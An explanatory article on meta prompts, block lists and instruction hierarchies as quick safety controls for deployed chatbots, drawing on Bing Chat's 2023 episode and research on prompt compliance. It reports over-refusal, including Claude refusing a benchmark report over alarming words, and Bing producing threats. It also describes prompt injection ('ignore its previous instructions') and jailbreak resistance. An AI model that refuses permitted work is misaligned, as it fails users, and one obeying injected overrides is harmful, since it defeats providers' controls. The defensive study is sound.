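# Meta prompts and block lists: safety controls that providers can change without retraining a language model

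## What surrounds the model in a deployed product

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to the text it receives. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model further, which takes time and computing power and can disrupt behaviour that was fine before.

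The provider, the organisation that runs a chatbot, usually surrounds the model with ordinary software that checks incoming messages, adds text to them and checks the replies. Two parts of this software serve as safety controls that the provider can change within hours. The meta prompt (also called the "system prompt", "system message" or "metaprompt") is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message in every request. The block list contains words, phrases or patterns, and when text matches an entry, the software stops it, replaces it or sends it for review. Editing either one doesn't change the model's weights.

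### The path of one request

Take a shop whose website has a support chatbot, and a customer who types: "I opened the headphones. Can I still return them?"

The software first compares the message with the entries on the shop's block list, if the shop has switched one on for inputs. It may also pass the message to a classifier, a separate model that scores text for a kind of harm such as hate speech or self-harm. A classifier has learned from examples what harmful text tends to look like, so it can flag a threat that contains no forbidden word, whereas a block list responds only to text that matches an entry. If either check blocks the message, the customer sees a refusal or a prewritten reply. Many companies get both checks from a cloud service. On Azure, where Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to other businesses, a filter runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classification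 models, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A business can also add a block list on a settings page. Under Microsoft's instructions, it types in a term or pattern, attaches the list to a filter, and turns it on for inputs, outputs or both.

The headphones question passes, and the software assembles the input for the model. The model retains nothing between requests, so each request must include everything that should affect the reply. An edited meta prompt can therefore take effect with the next request. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each request to the Bing search engine's chat feature included four things: the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the meta prompt and the top search results.

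The shop's input would be structured similarly. Its meta prompt might resemble the sample for an electronics retailer in Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, which includes the line "Do not discuss competitors or make comparisons" and a fixed sentence for questions the chatbot cannot answer. Instead of search results, the software would fetch the shop's returns policy. Developers call this grounding, which means supplying documents so that the model bases its reply on them and not only on what it learned in training. Bing's version was more elaborate. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, the search executive Jordi Ribas described a component called the Orchestrator, which generated a series of internal search queries for each question and fed the results to the model.

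The model then generates a reply from the assembled text, which includes the meta prompt. No separate mechanism enforces the meta prompt's instructions, and how closely the reply follows them depends on the model's weights.

The software can also check the model's reply with lists and classifiers before the customer sees it. In Bing, if a reply was flagged, the software could withhold it, steer the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search results. A Microsoft vice-president demonstrated such a diversion on television in March 2023, in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. When asked about making a bomb at home, Bing apologised that it did not know how to discuss the topic, then changed the subject to penguins. Nothing on the screen showed whether a list, a classifier or the meta prompt had produced the refusal, and anyone who studies such a product from outside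 has the same difficulty.

In the last step, display, Bing's software added citations to the reply so that users could check it against the web pages, and attached items such as weather or sports results. The software also ended the session after a set number of turns, where a turn is one question and its reply.

### What training fixes and what an edit can change

After a long first round of training on general text, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements to shift its behaviour in a particular direction. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates pairs of outputs, people choose the one they prefer from each pair, and further training adjusts the model towards those choices. Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing's chatbot, described the method this way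 in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* describes the company's work with OpenAI on this method as a way to build safety into the model itself. The results are stored in the model's weights, which edits to the surrounding software cannot change.

A classifier has its own weights, and teaching it to recognise a new kind of harm may require new training. But the score at which the software acts on the classifier's output is a setting that the provider can change the same day.

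| Part of the product | What it consists of | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Weights | Further training, or a switch to another model |
| Classifier | Weights and a threshold for action | Training for the weights; a new setting for the threshold |
| Meta prompt | Text | Editing the text |
| Block list | Words, phrases, patterns | Adding or deleting an entry |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the software fetches for each request | Changing the collection, the search or the amount sent |
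| Limit on conversation length | A number | Changing the number |
| Prewritten replies and notices | Text | Editing the text |

In every row but the first, the provider can make some changes on the day it decides on them. That does not mean it should release them before measuring their side effects.

### Bing Chat and the names of the controls

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The chat feature ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the public had not yet seen. Within days journalists were publishing conversations in which the chatbot went by the name Sydney, produced threats and professed feelings. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published the best-known one.

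Microsoft attributed the trouble to long sessions. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, the company reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that its designers had not intended. It offered two explanations. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes takes on the tone of the messages it receives. Both explanations make sense because the software includes the recent conversation in each request, so after an hour of provocation, much of the model's input consists of provocative messages.

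Microsoft's remedy was to limit the length of chats. Its follow-up post, *The new Bing & Edge*, announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, "starting today". At the end of a session, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new one. According to Microsoft's data, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the daily cap affected few people. Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns the following week. Digital Trends (2023) reported that the daily limit rose from 50 to 60, then to 100 on 24 February and 120 on 8 March, when the session limit also rose to ten. Microsoft made all these changes within about a month of the launch, and changing a turn limit requires no retraining.

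Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told CBS News that the engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. This is the company's own account, and the only parts of the fix mentioned in the broadcast are limits on questions and conversation length. A turn limit keeps users from reaching the long conversations in which the behaviour appeared, but it does not change the model's tendency to behave that way in them. The cap also made Bing less appealing to the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, who had tried it before and after and told Smith that it was no longer fun.

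Microsoft also updated the service several times in response to user feedback, according to a company statement that Fortune (2023) reported in mid-February. By April, *The new Bing* described daily changes during the preview, some to improve the product and some to add or improve safeguards. Microsoft did not break these changes down, so outsiders cannot tell how many were edits to the meta prompt.

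In that April document, Microsoft also defines the metaprompt for the public as "a program that serves to guide the system's behavior" and gives a sample line, "communicate in the user's language of choice". The word "program" is imprecise, because a language model only takes a meta prompt into account, whereas a computer executes a program's instructions exactly. Alongside the metaprompt, Microsoft lists classifiers, which flag search queries, chat prompts and generated replies, and the limit on turns, which it presents as a remedy for "conversational drift". Users also had to sign in with a Microsoft account, partly so that the company could act against those who broke its code of conduct.

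The document does not contain the words "block list". Microsoft mentions "content filters" without explaining what they match or how anyone maintains them. The omission fits what Wallach said in her interview later that year. She said filtering had long been the main way to mitigate harms from AI systems, especially those that generate language, and that developers did it with block lists, allow lists (which name what may pass), hand-written rules or classifiers. Filtering was everywhere in deployed products, she said, but people seldom discussed it or were open about what their filters did. She had research under way on how practitioners use and evaluate filters.

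Wallach distinguished between filtering the training data, the inputs and the outputs. Only input and output filters are quick controls, since a change to the training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

She described meta-prompting as one of the newer approaches, already common in products built on large language models. The developer adds contextual instructions to the user's message. In her example, the developer tells a chatbot to be informative and actionable and to avoid stereotypes and demeaning content. She added that users can get around such instructions. Early users of Bing Chat did it simply by telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a form of prompt injection. Most products, she said, therefore combined several methods in the hope that each would catch what the others missed. Two controls add little to each other if they fail on the same inputs,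 and only testing can show whether they do.

Microsoft organised this testing as a sequence of identifying, measuring and mitigating harms. To identify harms, people try to provoke them, which is known as red teaming. For Bing, this began in late summer 2022 on GPT-4 alone, without added safeguards, and continued with repeated rounds on the finished application. Red teaming shows that a bad output is possible but not how common it is among millions of conversations. To measure that, Microsoft built a partly automated system that simulated conversations and labelled them. Mitigation covers the controls already described. Microsoft repeated the measurements each time the product or a safeguard changed.

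Wallach was firm that a team should measure a harm after identifying it and before trying to mitigate it. Without a measurement, the team does not know how serious the harm is and cannot tell afterwards whether the remedy worked. To measure a harm, the provider has to write down what counts as unacceptable. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the definition must distinguish a chatbot that threatens violence from one that recounts a violent film plot, which may be doing its job.

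### The layers of control in 2026

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, its current guidance for companies that build on Azure, keeps the three stages and adds a fourth, "operate". In this stage, a company releases the system to a limited group first, plans how to roll it back, and sets up a way to block problematic prompts and responses as close to real time as possible. If an unforeseen harm appears, Microsoft advises blocking first, then investigating and building a lasting solution. A block list suits the first step because a new entry affects only the text that matches it, whereas a new line in the meta prompt goes into every request.

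The same guidance arranges the safeguards in four layers. The innermost is the model itself, as fine-tuned by its developers. The next is the safety system, which on Azure means the filters that Microsoft now calls guardrails. The third is the application layer, which includes the meta prompt and the design of the interface. The outermost, "positioning", is what the provider tells users about the product's abilities and limits. An older version of the guidance, Microsoft's *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI*, had separate layers for "metaprompt and grounding" and for user experience.

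Companies also divide the work by layer. The model and the safety system are usually common to many applications, as Microsoft noted in a post on its Azure blog, while the meta prompt and the interface vary with each product's purpose. Block lists are part of the shared safety system's settings, but the customer can write the entries.

Requests often pass through more steps than they did in 2023 because many products are now agents, in which the model can also use tools, for example to look up an order or send an email. Microsoft's guardrail documentation lists four points at which a control can scan text: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in mid-2026. The documentation also states that a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so a check that the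 provider leaves out of the agent's version does not run, even if the model's version includes it.

Microsoft offers templates and sample lines for the meta prompt but warns that their effectiveness varies by application, so each provider has to write and test its own. Two chatbots with the same weights and filters can answer the headphones question differently because one company instructs the model to send the customer to a returns page and the other instructs it to resolve the issue in the chat.

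## How a meta prompt changes what the model says

The software first converts the text assembled for a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The meta prompt's tokens come first, followed by the conversation's. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that means "stop".

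Let s be the meta prompt, x the conversation and y a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of that reply is

p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The weights define the function p, and s is one of its inputs. When a provider changes the meta prompt from s to s′, the model samples its next reply from p(y | s′, x), which is a different distribution over replies even though no weight has changed.

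Since s appears in every factor, a rule in the meta prompt can affect every word of the reply. Each word also depends on the reply's earlier words, so if a reply has begun "The usual dose is", a number is likely to come next even if the meta prompt forbids doses.

Editing a meta prompt changes how likely the model is to give a particular reply, but seldom makes a reply impossible. Suppose a new line cuts the chance of a forbidden answer from 30% to 1%. A developer who tries the question ten times will probably never see the forbidden answer, but a service that receives the question 10,000 times a day will still give it about 100 times each day. The new line also goes into every other request, so it can change answers to questions its author did not consider.

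### Why models follow the meta prompt

In the formula, s has no authority over x, because both are just tokens. A model with only its first round of training might respond to a list of rules and a question by adding more questions, as if continuing a document. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model on conversations in a fixed format, in which special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a role name shows who supplied it.

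OpenAI (2025) published the message format for gpt-oss, its models whose weights anyone can download, and warns that the models do not work correctly without it. Each message consists of an opening marker, the name of a role, a second marker, the text and a closing marker. The opening marker is token number 200006, and the software can stop users from forging one by encoding everything they type as ordinary text. The input ends with the start of an assistant message, which the model completes. A provider's meta prompt goes into a message with the role "developer", because the format reserves the "system" role for details such as the current date and how much the model should reason.

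Some formats have no separate place for a meta prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in prose and answering in a data format. They compared how often a model followed an instruction when it arrived as a meta prompt and when both instructions came from the user. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the two rates differed by two percentage points. That model's template merges the meta prompt into the user's message, which plausibly explains the small difference.

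Role markers identify the source of an instruction, but the model also has to learn which source to follow when instructions conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the models of the time often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and web pages. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above search results and other tool outputs.

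Their training data included both compatible and conflicting instructions. To make compatible ones, they had a model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, which they placed at different levels of the hierarchy. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. In one example, the developer asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text tells the model to become a "greeting bot". The correct answer lists the verbs in that instruction. If there was no way to proceed, the model learned to refuse.

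The training improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its meta prompt by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, messages designed to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this.

Later work changed the training method or added levels. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about conflicts between the meta prompt and the user's message before answering. Claude 4 Sonnet created these conflicts by rewriting half of the user messages. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the meta prompt as a constraint and maximises usefulness to the user within it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level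 Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's meta prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises this whole approach because developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn only a handful of ranks. It is unclear whether these models can handle instructions from the many more sources an agent may have.

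*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. At each role, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it skips the role. In symbols, if Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still allowed and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

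Suppose the developer forbids medicine doses, and a user asks for a dose and wants the reply in Spanish. No permitted reply does everything the user wants, so the formula, taken literally, discards the whole message, including the request for Spanish. Guo and colleagues' written explanation is more sensible because it discards only the instructions that conflict with the developer's.

Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking by having a second model write hostile messages and revise them according to how well they worked. Short programs checked whether GPT-5-Mini's replies still obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The tasks were simple, such as never using a certain word, but the training also made the model safer. With a written safety policy in its meta prompt, the model behaved unsafely in 6.6% of a set of difficult conversations before the training and 0.7% after it. How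 much a provider can achieve by editing a meta prompt therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

The ranking also limits what a provider can change. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the hard rules at the top, but they can change a larger set of defaults.

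### The parts of a safety meta prompt

Microsoft recommends that a meta prompt cover the chatbot's role and task, its audience and tone, the limits of its scope, safety rules, and any tools or documents it can use.

Stating the role also helps the model decide which requests to turn down. In Wallace and colleagues' scheme, a model should not comply with a request that is merely unrelated to the provider's purpose, such as a question about fluid dynamics put to a car salesman's chatbot. The model can apply this test only if the meta prompt specifies what the chatbot is for.

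The main line on prohibited content in Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* rules out anything that could cause physical or emotional harm, even when a user asks for it or invents circumstances to justify it, for example by putting the request in a story or claiming an emergency.

A prohibition alone leaves open what the model should do instead, so Microsoft advises providers to specify this. Its template for copyrighted text instructs the model to politely refuse to reproduce a work and to offer a short description or summary. Such instructions have a moderate effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of meta prompt while keeping the requests the same. Instructions to ask a question when the user's intent was unclear raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%,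 and instructions to offer safe alternatives raised the share of replies that did so from 2.8% to 6.8%. The figures for safe alternatives are less certain because a language model labelled the replies, and most of its disagreements with a human checker involved that category.

For chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, the templates instruct the model to take facts only from those documents and to tell the user when the documents do not contain enough information. In a summary, the model must not change dates, numbers or names.

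These parts can contradict one another, particularly after months of quick additions. Microsoft warns against combining "be comprehensive" with "be brief" unless one clearly has priority. Under an OpenAI rule, which appears in a prompt that Guo and colleagues used to check replies, the later of two instructions with equal authority replaces the earlier one. Many models favor the earlier one instead. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, including gpt-oss, with two conflicting lines in the same system or developer message. The models followed the second line only 11% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. A provider that adds a correction at the end of a long meta prompt without removing the old rule may therefore see little change.

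### A pharmacy's chatbot and two versions of a rule

Imagine a pharmacy whose website has a chatbot for questions about stock, orders and opening hours. The staff discover that it also tells customers how much medicine to take. When a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old, it replies with a figure in milligrams. The figure may be right, but the chatbot has no information about the child's weight or other medicines, and the pharmacy wants a pharmacist to answer such questions. The same afternoon, someone adds a line to the meta prompt:

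> Be careful with medical questions and always put the customer's safety first.

This states a priority but does not define a medical question or specify how the model should respond to one. A reply that gives the dose and adds "check with your doctor" arguably complies, and so does a refusal to discuss whether the pharmacy has ibuprofen in stock. How the model responds depends on its training, so another model, or the next version of the same one, may respond differently.

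A more precise rule might be:

> Do not state how much of a medicine to take, how often to take it or the maximum amount, even if the customer says a doctor has approved it. This rule also covers medicines sold without a prescription. Say that a pharmacist can answer, and give the pharmacy's phone number. You may still answer questions about stock, prices and opening hours. If someone may have taken too much, tell the customer to call the emergency services at once. If you are unsure whether a question is about a dose, refer it to the pharmacist.

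Now the reply with a dose and a disclaimer clearly breaks the rule, and the customer who wants to know about stock should get an answer. But the rule still leaves some cases undecided. If the parent asks "Is 200 mg too much?", the chatbot can answer yes or no without stating an amount. Someone may ask about a dose for a dog, or about vitamin D, which may or may not count as a medicine. A customer who asks whether the 200 mg tablets are in stock has mentioned an amount, so the chatbot could follow the last sentence of the rule and send that customer to the pharmacist for no reason. The pharmacy could close each gap with another sentence, but first it has to decide what the chatbot should do.

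Models may fill some of the gaps sensibly on their own. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models to use good judgement where their instructions do not apply, while staying faithful to human intent. A model that does this well would recognise that answering yes or no about 200 mg defeats the purpose of the rule. The pharmacy would have to test whether its own model recognises this.

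Gupta and Tanwisuth compared three levels of precision that closely match this example: a vague priority, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a default for uncertain cases. When a new meta prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. To separate the two, they used signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe ones that it refuses, then

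d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse in general.

As the meta prompts became more precise, average d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), while average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36. For a model with exactly these averages, the formulas imply that switching from the vague prompt to the explicit one with a default would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4.6% to 5.8%.

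The case for the precise rule is stronger at the pharmacy than in the study. The researchers took their requests from general safety benchmarks, and models already learn in training to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. No model learns in training that this pharmacy wants a person to answer questions about doses, so the precise rule gives the model information it would otherwise lack. The pharmacy would still need to check how many stock questions the chatbot now turns away.

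### What happens inside the model

An earlier study of models' internal states had found the same pattern. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety prompts help models recognise harmful requests or only make them more likely to refuse. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They gave the questions to eight small open models, with and without a safety prompt, and recorded each model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes from the input just before it begins to reply.

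When they reduced these lists to two dimensions and plotted them, the harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without any safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a direction where refusals were more common, but did not noticeably increase the separation between them.

The effect on replies varied widely between models. With no safety prompt, Meta's Llama 2 chat model complied with none of the harmful questions and refused 4% of the harmless ones. Meta's own safety prompt raised refusals of harmless questions to 21% and could not improve on the model's zero compliance with harmful ones. For an early Mistral model, the same prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 65% to 20%, while a shortened version cut it only to 55%.

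These were small models from 2023, and judging separation from a plot is imprecise. But Gupta and Tanwisuth reached a similar conclusion from the replies alone, with models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They tested those two and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only about 30 requests each. They also found that d′ depended far more on the model than on the kind of meta prompt. A provider whose chatbot cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones will probably gain more from switching models than from rewriting the meta prompt.

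The method in *HARC* (2026) builds on earlier research into models' hidden states. Researchers found a "refusal direction" in these states. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers later found a separate direction for harmfulness. These findings help to explain why a meta prompt can change a model's refusals without improving its recognition of harm, since the prompt could push the model along the refusal direction only.

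Zheng and colleagues also tried to make a safety prompt more selective. Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside it, so that the model would be more likely to refuse harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Adjusting Meta's safety prompt this way reduced compliance with harmful requests on a standard test from 10.3% to 1.4%. But the adjusted prompt is no longer readable text, and a provider that uses a model through a cloud service usually has no way to supply it.

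*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined conflicts between the meta prompt and the user, as well as conflicts over social cues such as authority or consensus. It found signals of conflict early in the model's processing. These signals were stronger for conflicts between the meta prompt and the user, but the model consistently resolved only the social conflicts.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that followed the meta prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A simple classifier could use the hidden state at the last token of the input to predict which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. It was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier that had only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions. The outcome was therefore largely settled before the model began its reply. Adding a chosen direction to the hidden state raised compliance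 with the meta prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. The instructions the researchers tested concerned format and style, so the results don't show whether safety rules behave the same way.

### What an edit costs

The pharmacy can write its new rule in minutes and start using it the same day. Further training is slower and can have side effects even when developers try to prevent them. Guo and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into their training to protect GPT-5-Mini's other abilities, but its win rate in general chat against an older OpenAI model still fell from 71% to 66%. When they left out the examples designed to prevent over-refusal, the retrained model's helpfulness score was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

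A meta prompt, however, adds text that the model must process with every request. If the pharmacy's precise rule is 120 tokens long, a service with a million requests a day processes an extra 120 million tokens daily. Longer inputs also slow the reply and leave less room in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Microsoft recommends concise meta prompts for these reasons and adds that shorter ones often perform better.

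Prompt caching reduces the processing that a meta prompt adds to each request. Many model services store the intermediate results for the start of a request and reuse them when another request starts with exactly the same tokens. This works because the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A meta prompt suits caching well because it comes first and is the same for every customer. If the provider puts the customer's name in the first line, the requests differ from that point on and the service can no longer reuse most of the stored results. After an edit, the service has to process the text from the first changed token onward once before it can reuse those results again. A cached meta prompt still takes up the same space in the context window.

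The provider may also need different wording for each model. To prevent demeaning content about disability, Microsoft suggests three lines for GPT-5, four for Claude Sonnet 4 and eleven for Llama 4, and tells providers to check the current recommendations because models change. The effect of a rule's position also varies by model. Laddha and colleagues found that when a policy in the opening system message conflicted with a later message, Alibaba's Qwen models followed the later message in most cases. In the cases where gpt-oss followed one of the two, it mostly followed the policy.

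A safeguard can stop helping when the model improves. Guo and colleagues tried several added safeguards, such as repeating the developer's instructions after the user's message. Most made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, but they helped the retrained version less and sometimes made it worse. A provider that upgrades its model therefore has to test its meta prompt again, including the lines that worked before.

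## How reliably models follow a meta prompt

Most models follow an instruction when nothing in the conversation conflicts with it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight open models instructions about language, format and style, and every model followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time. When the user asked for the opposite, the rate ranged from 10% to 96% across models. A developer who tests a new rule with a few questions that don't conflict with it therefore learns little about how reliably the model will follow it when a user pushes against it.

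### When the user asks for something else

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when the meta prompt and the user's message conflict. They combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one requirement in the meta prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts in all. A program checked which requirement each reply met.

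The six models met a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When the user's message conflicted with the meta prompt, they followed the meta prompt far less often, from an average of 9.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, to 45.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time. When both conflicting requirements were in the user's message, all six models tended to write in lowercase and to write more than ten sentences. A meta prompt that asks for what the model would have done anyway will therefore look more effective than it is.

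It is debatable how many of these replies were mistakes. A company that sets a length of ten sentences may not mind if the model writes five at a customer's request, and OpenAI's Model Spec lets users change many defaults. Geng and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the meta prompt. GPT-4o's compliance on the short prompts rose from 47% to 64%, so it still failed more than a third of the time when the provider's wishes were clear.

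*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is less open to this objection, because the meta prompt often defines the whole job. In one task, the meta prompt tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user asks for a Spanish translation. The test has 3,538 examples in nine tasks. The researchers ran 13 models under three conditions: all instructions in one message, instructions in separate messages that agreed, and instructions in separate messages that conflicted. GPT-4o scored 91.9, 91.0 and 70.0. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0, so splitting the instructions into separate messages lowered its score by 13.5 points even when they agreed. These averages include tasks where the conflicting instruction came from a tool. On single-turn formatting rules, where the user contradicted the meta prompt, GPT-4o fell from 89.0 to 49.5, close to what Geng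 and colleagues had found.

The best models of 2026 have largely overcome this failure. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a meta prompt and a user's request, running each conflict five times. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Average compliance with the meta prompt was 84.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B scored only 60.4%. GPT-4o's 47% came from a different test, so comparing it with these figures doesn't give the size of the improvement. But GPT 5.4 scored 97.9% on rules about language, wording and structure, a category that resembles the 2025 conflicts.

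Compliance also depended on what the rule was about. Across the 32 configurations, models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on a particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A provider that wants no tool use would do better to disconnect the tools than to forbid them in the meta prompt.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that two smaller open models, both from the Llama family, followed an instruction less often when it was in the meta prompt than when it was the first of two conflicting instructions in the user's message. In Google's newer Gemma 4 family, the smallest model followed the instruction about equally often in both cases, and the largest followed it 45 percentage points more often when it was in the meta prompt.

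A reply that breaks the meta prompt seldom mentions the conflict. The models that Geng and colleagues tested acknowledged it in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies. Laddha and colleagues studied almost 1.9 million replies and found that at most 2.9% of replies to a pair of conflicting instructions pointed out the conflict or hedged. Their keyword search may have missed some. Still, a provider can't expect to find these failures by searching its logs for replies that mention contradictory instructions.

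Better training raises compliance considerably. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, its average score on 16 tests of instruction priority rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B on realistic meta prompts with good and bad replies. It then outperformed GPT-4o mini on all their tests of meta prompt compliance, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to respect instruction priority. Simpler training by Geng and colleagues improved a Llama model of the same size only inconsistently. A provider that rents a model through a cloud service usually has to wait for the developer to do such training and then switch to the new version.

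Even such training leaves some failures, and determined users can sometimes get round a meta prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for unwanted behaviours that models pick up from their training data. When the researchers added the long, careful meta prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the search found far fewer of these behaviours, but still some. A meta prompt only changes the odds of a bad reply, and its effect varies so much between models and between rules that a provider has to measure it for its own product rather than rely on a published average.

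### Many rules in one prompt

The conflicts described so far involved one or two rules, but real meta prompts have more. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from the GPT Store and HuggingChat, two public collections of custom chatbots, and found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt that were specific enough to mark as passed or failed. To test how many rules a model can handle, they added up to 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring a specific text under a specific condition. Although none of the rules conflicted with the user's messages, the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did better than GPT-4o.

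Arithmetic explains part of such declines when a reply counts as correct only if it obeys every rule. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, it follows all the rules in 36% of replies when there are 20 rules and in under 2% when there are 80. At 99% per rule, the figures are 82% and 45%.

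Tests with instructions from real agent applications fit this pattern. In *AGENTIF* (2025), these instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 rules. The best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely, according to Kutomanov's review of the field, *Instruction Capacity* (2026). A model that obeyed each of 12 rules 90% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 12 about 28% of the time. For most providers, the problem is less serious than these figures suggest, because many rules don't apply to a given request, such as the pharmacy's rule about doses when a customer asks about opening hours.

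Other tests measure the share of rules that a reply follows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, each listed as a separate instruction. With 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them. Models also tended to follow instructions earlier in the list more reliably.

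This limit no longer holds. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of the test by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. Three of the original models performed about as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750. With a list of 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half and GPT 5.5 included 99%. Arize had to remove alarming words such as "anthrax" from the list because Claude otherwise refused to write the report.

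Including words from a list is an easy kind of rule, though, because the words don't contradict one another and a model that reasons can check them off. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) combined up to 20 instructions of different kinds. On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when given one, 85% when given five and 59% when given 20. GPT-5-mini fell from 94% to 21%. In a related test with requests for advice, the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, clashed with the others more than any other. Part of the decline therefore comes from rules that are hard to satisfy together, which a better memory for lists would not fix. The ranking of the models also changed with the task, and GPT-5-mini did as well as Sonnet on programming problems.

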